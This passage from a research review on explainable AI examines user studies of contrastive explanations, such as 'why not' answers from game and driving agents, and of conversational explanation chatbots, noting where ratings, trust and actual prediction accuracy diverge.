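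Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed. Because most answers were correct, the main measure was response time, adjusted for each person's average. Participants also rated how difficult each prediction was.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct with complete / contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% / 80% |
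| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Contrastive explanations never did significantly better on any of the three measures.

The two combinations with trees of equal size show that the contrast itself had drawbacks. When both trees were large, people were significantly slower with the contrastive one, and when both were small, they found the contrastive one significantly harder. In the last row, the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, yet people were no faster with it. They answered more questions correctly, but only about four more out of 50.

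### The cost of remembering the foil

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled because they had to keep Alice's rule in mind. They remembered it, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through the contrastive block. But recalling the rule and applying it to a new square still takes effort that a complete tree does not require.

One result may count against this explanation. The researchers designed about half of the contrastive questions to lead to "same as Alice" and the other half to lead directly to an action. Their appendix reports a non-significant result (p = 0.60) for a test of "contrast reference impact" but doesn't describe the test. If it compared these two kinds of question, people were not clearly slower when they had to use Alice's rule. They might then have been slowed by holding the rule in memory throughout the block, whether or not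 a question needed it.

The experiment was also a hard test for contrastive explanations because participants had only just learned Alice's rule. In ordinary use, the foil should be something the person already expects, such as what they would do themselves or how last year's version of the robot behaved. Someone who worked with that version for months can probably recall its behaviour with far less effort than participants needed to recall Alice's rule.

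Narayanan and colleagues used only trees that fitted on a screen and that people could follow. They expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably with complete explanations when the complete ones are much larger. This is plausible, since the reduction in length measured in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* grew with the size of the complete explanation. But even a shortened explanation of a very large policy could be too long to use, and the experiment did not test a policy of that size.

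### Asking a StarCraft II agent "why not?"

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports the result that most favours contrastive answers. The researchers used a graph of causes and effects to explain individual actions of an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In the game, workers build supply depots, depots and barracks affect how many units the agent has, and units destroy the enemy's units and buildings, which earns rewards. The researchers specified the arrows in the graph, and a program estimated the strength of each effect from the agent's recorded games.

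Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program produces an answer in four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the depot to the rewards.
2. It does the same for the barracks.
3. It estimates the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. In this example, the agent has one depot and would need three.
4. It keeps what differs between the two cases, here the number of depots, and adds the goal.

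The resulting text explains that a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It leaves out the figures one and three and doesn't mention barracks. A reader learns what depots are for, but not when the agent would build barracks instead.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly into four groups. One group watched clips of the game without explanations, and another read which relevant variable each action was likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version of them. People in the explanation groups could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action.

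All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. The averages out of 16 were 10.9 with causal explanations, 10.2 with the detailed version, 9.0 with relevant variables and 8.5 without explanations. Participants given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given relevant variables and those given no explanations. The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

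A person who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people learned little from the clips alone that helped them predict the agent. The causal group scored 2.4 points more than the group without explanations, which is equivalent to correcting slightly more than one wrong answer. Participants did somewhat worse when they had to combine causes from different training clips to predict new behaviour.

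People who read causal explanations did not give significantly higher ratings for understanding than those in the two comparison groups, and trust did not differ significantly either. Experiments on explanations more often find the reverse, in which ratings improve but performance does not.

These results are good evidence for causal explanations, but they do not show that the contrast helped. Both causal groups could ask "why?" as well as "why not?", and they also saw part of the causal graph. Comparing them with a group that had the same graph but only "why" answers would have isolated the effect of the contrast.

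In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) compared causal graphs with SHAP values, an attribution output. Their program removes two restrictions of the earlier method by working out the arrows from recorded games and by not attaching each arrow to a single action. Eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later in the game MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct with the graph for the current situation, compared with four out of eight with SHAP values.

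This result is promising but rests on very little data. If each player answered one question in each condition, four players did better with the graph and none did worse, and a difference at least that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight. Players with SHAP values could also look at earlier moments of the game, while those with the graph could not. The graphs were also not strictly contrastive, because they showed how changing one quantity would affect another but did not give players an answer about a particular foil.

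### Showing where the other action would have led

A program can also show the foil on video. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a simulated car on a motorway. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-ranked action once and then follow its usual policy for a few more steps. The viewer sees the real car and a red rectangle where it would have been after the other action.

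The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two rewards mattered more to each agent. This task tests whether people understand an agent's preferences, but not whether they can predict its next action.

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies comparing COViz with reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits the total reward an agent expects into its sources. Both studies also tested the two explanations together, and the first included a video summary without either. Participants in the first study each saw one type of explanation, and those in the second each saw three.

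| What people saw | Correct in study 1 (115 people) | Correct in study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward decomposition was significantly better than every alternative in both studies. The two methods did not differ significantly from each other. The paper describes each method alone as better than random, which can be right only if participants had more than two answers to choose from.

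Amitai and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. But the bar chart shown on its own gave expected rewards only for the chosen action, while the one combined with the video also gave them for the alternative. Some of the improvement could therefore come from contrasting the rewards rather than from adding the video. A group shown both sets of bars without the video would have tested this. If that group had done well, the result would have been stronger evidence for contrast than any from COViz alone.

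People did not recognise which explanation helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, although they were right least often with it. Twenty-six ranked the combination last, and one participant found it too confusing.

*ACTER* (2024) made a cleaner comparison, between explanations that only identified an earlier action that had led to failure and explanations that also gave an alternative that would have prevented it. The result I can rely on here concerns ratings. Participants rated the explanations with the alternative higher on every measure of quality, which suggests that people appreciate a foil when it tells them what should have happened instead.

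### "Why not" answers about goals, cars and robot teams

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, explained a program that infers a player's goal from their moves. To answer "why this goal?", their system finds the move with the highest weight of evidence, the measure that Le and colleagues used for house prices. To answer "why not that goal?", it finds the move that counts most against the other goal and adds what the player would have done instead. For example, the player moved right but would have moved up to reach the other goal.

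In the first study, three people wrote explanations for 15 scenes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The system chose the same move as these people in 11 scenes for "why" questions and in 14 for "why not" questions. Where the answers to "why" differed, the people had often given the same move for both questions. This fits Lipton's view that a plain "why" question usually has an unstated foil.

In the second study, 60 people saw either the program's output alone or the output with both "why" and "why not" answers. Those who saw the answers identified the goals more accurately, but the reported p-value was 0.05, right at the usual limit for significance. They also rated the program as significantly more reliable and safer, but their ratings of its predictability and their confidence in it were not significantly higher. Because the study compared the answers only with no explanation, it cannot show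 whether "why not" answers add anything to "why" answers. The test was also rather easy, because an explanation of why the program inferred a goal can reveal the goal.

In *Towards Accountability*, a study of self-driving cars with 101 people, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues compared explanations that answered different kinds of question, including "why" and "why not". They found that contrastive explanations benefited accountability and that the type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. A likely reason is that after a collision people already want to know why the car did not brake or turn, whereas on an uneventful drive they may not be wondering about any alternative.

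*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a new method for answering questions about teams of robots. If someone asks why two robots don't do task C when only task A is complete, the system might answer that task B may have to come first. The researchers compared these answers with those from a simpler method that explains each robot separately and merges the results. All 21 participants used both methods, and they answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with the new method, including those that followed a "why not" answer.

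The difference for "why not" questions was extremely large, at almost three standard deviations, probably because the merged answers were so poor. They could include irrelevant conditions and omit dependencies between robots. Both methods answered the same "why not" questions, so this experiment shows that the content of a contrastive answer matters, but not that contrastive answers are better than other kinds.

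### When a foil saves effort

In the maze example, suppose answering a question in the tree takes one unit of effort and answering one from memory takes m units. At Bob's square, the complete explanation takes 3 units and the contrastive one takes 1 + 2m. The contrastive explanation is easier only if m is less than 1, meaning that recalling a step of Alice's rule is easier than reading it. This is unlikely for a rule someone has just memorised, but quite likely for a habit of their own or the behaviour of a familiar machine.

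The task matters as much as the person's memory. Participants in the maze experiment had to name Bob's action, which they could do without knowing anything about Alice. If they had been asked where Bob differs from Alice, those with the complete explanation would have had to compare two policies, while those with the contrastive explanation would have been given the answer. Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Amitai and Amir that had such a task. People chose the better of two agents more successfully after seeing where the agents disagreed than after seeing a complete summary of each.

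A foil that the person would not have considered can also give them more work. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a system that explains how a ship plans to avoid a collision. The planner gives each route a total cost, which includes collision risk and deviation from the planned course. The system compares the proposed route with the original and with another alternative, and for each comparison it gives the cost that the proposal reduces most.

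Four experienced officers tried the system, without another type of explanation to compare it with. They generally rated the contrasts as useful, but their answers suggested that the extra information added to their workload. One officer largely ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved. One also objected to alternatives in which the ship slows down, since officers rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

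Four opinions cannot show how such a system would affect safety, but they support letting people ask about an alternative instead of always showing one. Researchers could test whether a familiar foil saves effort by giving an updated robot to people who have worked with the old version for months. Some would read the new robot's complete policy and others only the changes, and both groups would then predict its actions and identify where it behaves differently than the old one.

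## Explanation as a conversation

Most of the ship's officers wanted to choose which alternative the system explained, which they could do if the system accepted questions. Lombrozo and Miller both describe explaining as an exchange in which the explainer responds to what the listener still needs to know. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) adds that these needs change from one turn to the next, so a fixed profile of the user cannot capture them. In the film-review experiments, people gave their input before the system selected any reasons, whereas in a conversation they select reasons with each question they ask.

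People who can question a system generally find facts about it faster and more accurately than people who search a dashboard. The evidence on whether they understand it better is mixed, and in one experiment a more fluent chatbot made people more likely to abandon correct answers.

### How a system turns a question into an explanation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues built an early system of this kind, which they describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). Suppose a doctor asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the predicted risk of diabetes for men over 20. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

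1. A language model translates the question into a short program: select the men over 20, lower their glucose by ten and calculate their risk.
2. The software runs this program on the actual prediction model and data.
3. A template turns the result into a sentence.

If the doctor then asks about raising glucose "for that group", the new program reuses the earlier selection. For a "why" question, the system calculates several LIME and SHAP explanations. It adds random noise to the features that each one ranks highest, and keeps the explanation for which the noise changes the prediction most.

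The templates cannot produce a made-up result, but the first step, translating the question, can go wrong. The best version translated between 64% and 77% of test questions exactly right, depending on the dataset.

The translation step also has to match each question to a suitable method. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used these pairs for a model that assesses loan applicants:

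| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How does this feature affect creditworthiness in general? | A plot of the model's output as the feature varies |
| Which features influenced this prediction most? | SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What would happen with different values? | A new prediction for those values |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | The path through a decision tree |

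Newer systems usually give a general-purpose language model a list of such functions and let it choose. If the language model also words the reply, it can misstate the result. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, avoided this by never showing the results to the language model. The language model chooses the function, and fixed templates display the output.

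### Looking up answers by chat or on a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant used one tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model and the other tool to answer five similar questions.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
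| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 75% | 86% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66% | 92% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 74% | 94% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 63% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, and they took half as long with TalkToModel. But a typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, and participants could ask TalkToModel exactly that. The test shows how easily people could look up a fact, not whether they could predict what the model would do with a new patient.

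Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about which features mattered most for an individual prediction. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features.

Barbu and colleagues saw the same difficulty with a model for heart disease. They asked participants which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of five answered correctly using a chatbot, but with a dashboard all five instead named the most important feature for the model as a whole. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, especially as the researchers excluded another five. The chatbot also confused one participant, who named the language model that ran the chat when asked to describe the model that made the predictions.

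### Discussing heatmaps with a chatbot

In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a discussion helps people understand an attribution output they have already seen. They recruited 60 people from business, engineering, the humanities and science, none of whom had worked on XAI research. Each person saw explanations of image classifiers from one of four methods: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores pixels using gradients collected along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

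The objective test used three classifiers with accuracies of 84%, 72% and 57%. For each of five images, all three gave the same label, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

Participants took this test and rated the explanations, then did both again after one of three activities. Twenty people discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had built from the general model LLaVA-1.5. Another 20 discussed it with LLaVA-1.5 itself. The control group reread the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

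To make EMCEE, the researchers had LLaVA-1.5 write imaginary conversations about explanations, removed answers that a second program classified as false, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this five times.

The table averages the reported results over the four explanation methods. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Rereading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifier, before and after | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
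| Change in perceived understanding | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Change in perceived usefulness | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Change in perceived ease of use | −0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Change in intention to use explanations | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Change in trust | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

The three groups' scores changed by significantly different amounts on the objective test (p = 0.007) and on every rating (p < 0.001). The researchers measured acceptance by combining usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. Conversation therefore improved both test scores and people's opinions, unlike many designs. An earlier experiment, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), found similar gains on the same kind of test when human experts secretly wrote the chatbot's replies.

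The gains from EMCEE on the objective test ranged from 12 points with Grad-CAM, where people already scored 80%, to 32 points with SHAP. But only five people used each combination of chatbot and explanation method, so these differences are very uncertain.

The test also measures a narrow kind of understanding. The researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation, one that highlighted distinctive parts of the object and avoided irrelevant ones. Someone who learned to pick the more sensible explanation could pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations do not always reflect how a classifier works, so choosing this way could mislead people when a poor classifier has a sensible-looking heatmap.

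### Longer conversations and wrong advice

He and colleagues got much less encouraging results when people had to make decisions. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice, while the dashboard group could also open the five kinds of explanation in separate tabs.

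Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot. The basic version offered questions as buttons. An "evaluative" version also steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their first decision. It still showed the AI's recommendation, so it was not a full test of Miller's proposal. The third version used GPT-4 and let people type any question.

The dashboard, basic chat and evaluative chat did not differ significantly on any measure of understanding, and trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots. These tests do not support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust.

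People who used the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse than the other three groups on what the researchers call objective understanding. This measure compares the three features people gave as reasons for their own decision with the features SHAP ranked highest. A low score could therefore mean that someone disagreed with the model rather than misunderstood it.

The results on reliance are clearer:

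| Help with the second decision | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to a correct answer when the AI was right | Decision accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Basic chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Evaluative chat | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

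Every group with explanations was significantly more likely than the advice-only group to abandon a correct answer. The GPT-4 group was also significantly more likely to do so than the dashboard group. These figures cover only cases in which the person started out right, so they measure a particularly harmful part of over-reliance. Decision accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.059), and every group did worse on average than the AI alone.

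The GPT-4 result warrants caution for two reasons. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had at most three chances to defend a correct answer. The researchers also added this group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. Still, the 18-point gap from the dashboard is large, and it fits their suggestion that fluent replies make people overestimate how well they understand the system.

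### Choosing the questions, or just getting more answers

A conversation could help because people choose the answers that fill gaps in their knowledge. It could also help simply because they receive more information, or spend more time on it, than the comparison group.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out time as the main cause by giving the control group 15 minutes to reread, but they did not control for access to information. Participants asked the two chatbots 358 questions, 87 of them about basic concepts, such as "What is a deep learning model?" The control group had no way to get answers to these.

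The difference between the chatbots also suggests that information mattered. Both groups could ask whatever they liked, but accuracy rose by 21 points with EMCEE and by 8 with LLaVA-1.5. The two groups should have improved about equally if being able to ask questions were enough. Raters judged about 83% of EMCEE's answers and 72% of LLaVA's to be factually correct, in a sample of 30 from each. The researchers do not report a direct test of the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

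Time alone is also a poor explanation for the benefits of conversation. In the loan experiment, people spent almost twice as long with the GPT-4 chatbot as with the dashboard but did not benefit from the extra time.

A better design gives both groups access to the same answers but lets only one group choose which to read. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues did this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the answers. The other clicked on questions in a menu and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups then predicted the model's output without seeing explanations.

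The dialogue group predicted significantly better (p = 0.004), although the report contained all the information available in the dialogue. The reported statistic implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is the best evidence that dialogue itself can improve behaviour prediction, but the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Among others, the researchers excluded participants who justified their final predictions with "work-life balance", an attribute filled with random values as an attention check. Participants may also have relied on it because they misunderstood the model, so this rule could have removed more poor learners from one group than from the other.

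It is also unclear why choosing helped. The people who improved most asked more questions than those who improved least, and they usually began with the most important features before exploring single ones. They seem to have benefited more from reading actively than from having things left out, though motivated people may both ask more and learn more. To separate these effects, researchers could pair each person in the dialogue group with someone who sees the same answers in the same order, for the same time, but has no choice. If the choosers still did better, choosing itself would be the cause. If both groups did equally well and beat the readers of the full report, the cause would be the selection of answers they saw.

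A language-model chatbot may help users little more than a good list of written questions and answers. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with a deliberately flawed model. Half could question a chatbot, and half could consult written questions and answers on the same topics. In a later test without this help, the chatbot group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for the other group. The chatbot group found 34% of the model's systematic errors, and the other group found 31%. The two groups' own rental predictions were about equally accurate.

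None of these differences was significant. The researchers doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. But with about 21 people per group, the difference in understanding could plausibly be anywhere from half a standard deviation against the chatbot to three-quarters of one in its favour. Participants also made only modest use of the help.

Extra text can raise ratings without any dialogue. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations written by a language model to SHAP charts, saliency maps and other displays raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Higher ratings after a chat are therefore weak evidence that people valued the conversation itself.

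### Using a question to detect a misreading

A person's question can also reveal a misunderstanding, which a fixed text cannot respond to. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model. One explanation used curves to show how an applicant's score would change as each feature varied. All nine thought the shape or size of a curve showed how important the feature was to the current score, which the curves do not show.

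Neither a dashboard showing the missing information nor an ordinary chatbot reliably corrected such mistakes. Even after reading the actual importance scores, one person still believed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. The chatbot had answered the question without pointing out the false assumption behind it.

The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and shows another explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people, some of whom saw feature-importance scores and others the curves. One group had no chatbot, and another had a version that only explained why the current explanation could not answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the correct response was that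 the explanation did not contain the answer.

| Help beforehand | Recognised what importance scores could not show | Recognised what the curves could not show |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that only explained the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 66% | 61% |

All the differences within each column are significant. The two chatbot groups asked about the same number of questions, around 12 each, over six to seven minutes. The full version's advantage must therefore come mainly from the content of its replies.

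The comparison with no chatbot is less informative, because that group received only a brief note about what its explanation showed and finished the study about six minutes sooner. A written list of common misreadings might have helped that group almost as much as a chatbot. But people with the full version also did significantly better on the questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both the scores and the curves, so the chatbots did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often.

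## Ratings, individual differences and pooled results

The chatbot studies tested people as well as asking for their opinions, but many studies of the new designs collected only ratings. This matters because people in several experiments did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how helpful people thought an explanation was and how well they identified an agent's goal.

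When results are pooled across studies, people given AI advice with explanations of any kind are only slightly more accurate than people given the advice alone. The pooled results show no sign that counterfactual explanations do better than attribution outputs, and they include little data on the other new designs.

### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Before the exercise experiment, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether ratings predict performance. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients in a meal. It was right in 75% of 24 cases, and its answers came with one of two explanations:

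- The example version showed four other meals that the AI considered similar.
- The ingredient version listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

Either version could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four similar meals made the confusion visible.

In the first of two online experiments, 183 people knew how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 had no AI.

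| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals preferred the ingredient lists to the examples and trusted them more, but they were significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice when shown the lists (p = 0.01). Each question had only two possible answers, and people followed wrong advice 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% with examples. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have recommended the ingredient lists and missed this problem. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the AI was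 wrong in only a quarter of cases and people did slightly better with the ingredient lists when it was right.

The preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains this. People who had to predict the AI could not ignore the explanations, so they favoured the version that took less thought. People judging meals could accept the advice, and may have taken a more demanding explanation as a sign of competence.

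A third study gives this idea some support. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. But most of these participants were graduate students, so they may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, which makes the reversal fairly convincing. But they compared only two designs, neither of them contrastive, and the experiments show only that ratings can be misleading, not how often they are. The evidence that explanations raised accuracy at all is weaker. Accuracy was 68% with advice alone and 74% with explanations, but only 19 people received advice alone, and the researchers analysed each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24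 different people.

The paper also warns against using behaviour prediction as a substitute for testing decisions. But its two tasks gave similar results for overall accuracy and differed only when the AI was wrong. A prediction test shows what people can learn from an explanation when they have to use it, which is useful to know even if many of them would ignore the explanation at work.

Ratings and test results also diverged in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026). In a laboratory, 64 people without expertise explored counterfactual explanations of a model. All could ask for new sets of counterfactuals. The settings stayed fixed for one group, the program varied them at random for another, and the third group could exclude features or change their weight.

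The groups did not differ significantly in tested understanding, but people with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration. This is some evidence against assuming that control over an explanation helps by itself, although with about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Trust tends to rise with almost any explanation. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports on 213 people who saw explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few attempts. Trust rose whether the explanation was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language, with no significant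 difference between the three (p = 0.26). Scores on questionnaire items about understanding and predicting the system did not rise in the same way.

More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, higher perceived understanding statistically accounted for some of the rise in trust. If people trust a system because they feel they understand it, an explanation that gives them a false sense of understanding could raise trust just as well.

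### Which explanations people prefer, and in what situation

People do not generally prefer contrastive explanations. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, recruited 839 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 698. Each person read one of six stories about an AI decision. The stories concerned a refused loan, a navigation app that predicted a late arrival, a good or bad medical result, and a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision.

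| Explanation | What it compares the person with | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All |
| Counterfactual | The same person in a hypothetical situation | Few |
| Contrast with others | Someone with the opposite outcome | Few |
| Contrast with the past | The same person, when the outcome was the opposite | Few |
| Short similar case | Someone with the same outcome | Few |
| Full similar case | Someone with the same outcome | All |

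Across all the stories, people ranked the complete explanation first for sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. The short similar case came last on all five. Counterfactuals came second to last for detail and understandability.

The one advantage of the short explanations was that people found it easier to tell important information from unimportant. But they felt that the complete explanation helped them most to understand why the AI had made its decision. This agrees with the small study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people thought very complete explanations were worth the effort.

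People's ranking of the explanations changed with the situation. In the loan story, they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with others best. In the late-arrival story, the contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation, and in the story about a bad medical result, the contrast with others did about as well as the complete one. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that contrasts were less effective in urgent situations and where people win or lose.

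A refused loan applicant can often apply again, so knowing what separates refusal from approval is unusually useful to them. That would explain why the loan story was the exception, but the study had only one story of this kind.

These rankings are weak evidence against contrastive explanations, for three reasons. Participants saw all six versions together, which favors a version that gives every reason over one that gives only a few. In the experiment on pancake-making robots and rescue drones, people who compared explanations side by side sometimes preferred the complete one, even though it had lowered confidence among those who read it alone. The researchers also chose the comparisons, so the explanations didn't answer questions that participants had asked.

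Ahn and colleagues' contrasts compared two different cases, such as an applicant who was refused and another who was approved, while the exercise experiment compared two recommendations for the same person. Ahn and colleagues therefore tested a looser idea of contrast, closer to a counterfactual that uses a real person instead of an imagined change.

Participants' written comments show that the choice of comparison matters. Seventeen people liked being compared with people similar to themselves, but only six liked being compared with someone who had the opposite outcome, and four liked being compared with their own past. Fourteen disliked being compared with others at all.

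Another 135 people judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a feature they considered important or irrelevant. In the loan story, some favoured any version that mentioned income or employment. This is a problem for ratings in general, because people may rate an explanation highly because it confirms what they already believe, whether or not the model works that way. Many also objected to explanations that mentioned gender, age or marriage. A designer who left those features out of the explanations would please users but hide what they most need to see if the model discriminates.

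### Whether the best design depends on the person

Ahn and colleagues also examined education, age, decision-making style and several other personal factors. Complete explanations seemed more understandable to people with more education. Most of the links were weak, with standardised coefficients of around 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation between people. The researchers tested many links, so some of the weakest could easily be due to chance.

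The rankings depended most on whether people felt that an explanation helped them understand the decision. That is almost the same as what the rankings measured, so it is little help in predicting which people each design suits.

A difference between people is a reason to personalise explanations only if it changes which design is best. Suppose design A raises accuracy by 10 points for one group and 4 for another, while design B raises it by 5 and 2. The first group gains more from either design, but A is better for both groups, so everyone should get A.

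In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) looked for a difference that does change the choice. They reanalysed two of their experiments, one on loan applications and one on job applications, with 242 people in total. Some participants had seen local explanations, which scored the features of the individual case, as SHAP does. Others had seen rules or summaries meant to convey the model's general logic. The reanalysis excluded participants who had seen counterfactuals.

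When the AI was right, people made more correct decisions with local explanations (p = 0.030). The reported coefficients imply these rates:

| AI's stated confidence | General logic | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

In these cases, deciding correctly means following the AI, so the result does not show that people could tell correct advice from wrong advice. The AI's confidence made a much larger difference than the type of explanation.

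For wrong advice given with low confidence, the effect of local explanations seemed to depend on need for cognition, a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking. Local explanations were associated with less over-reliance among people who scored low on this trait and more among those who scored high. A reversal like this would justify personalised explanations. It is also surprising, since people who enjoy thinking might be expected to notice more mistakes.

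This result is based on only 133 decisions, about one for every two participants, and has a p-value of 0.041. The percentages in the paper's text also do not match its coefficients. In the text, over-reliance falls from 28% to 11% for people who scored low, but the coefficients imply a fall from about 81% to 62%. Both show a decrease, but the size of the effect is too unreliable to guide interface design.

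Need for cognition showed no such pattern in the exercise experiment, although open-minded participants appeared to learn more from predicted foils. In the house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues found that men made larger errors than women and relied less on the AI. They had not planned to study gender and could not explain the difference by age, education or experience. They also did not show that men and women did best with different explanations, which a designer would need to know.

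### What the combined studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. To put different tests on one scale, it divides each difference between groups by the standard deviation of individual scores.

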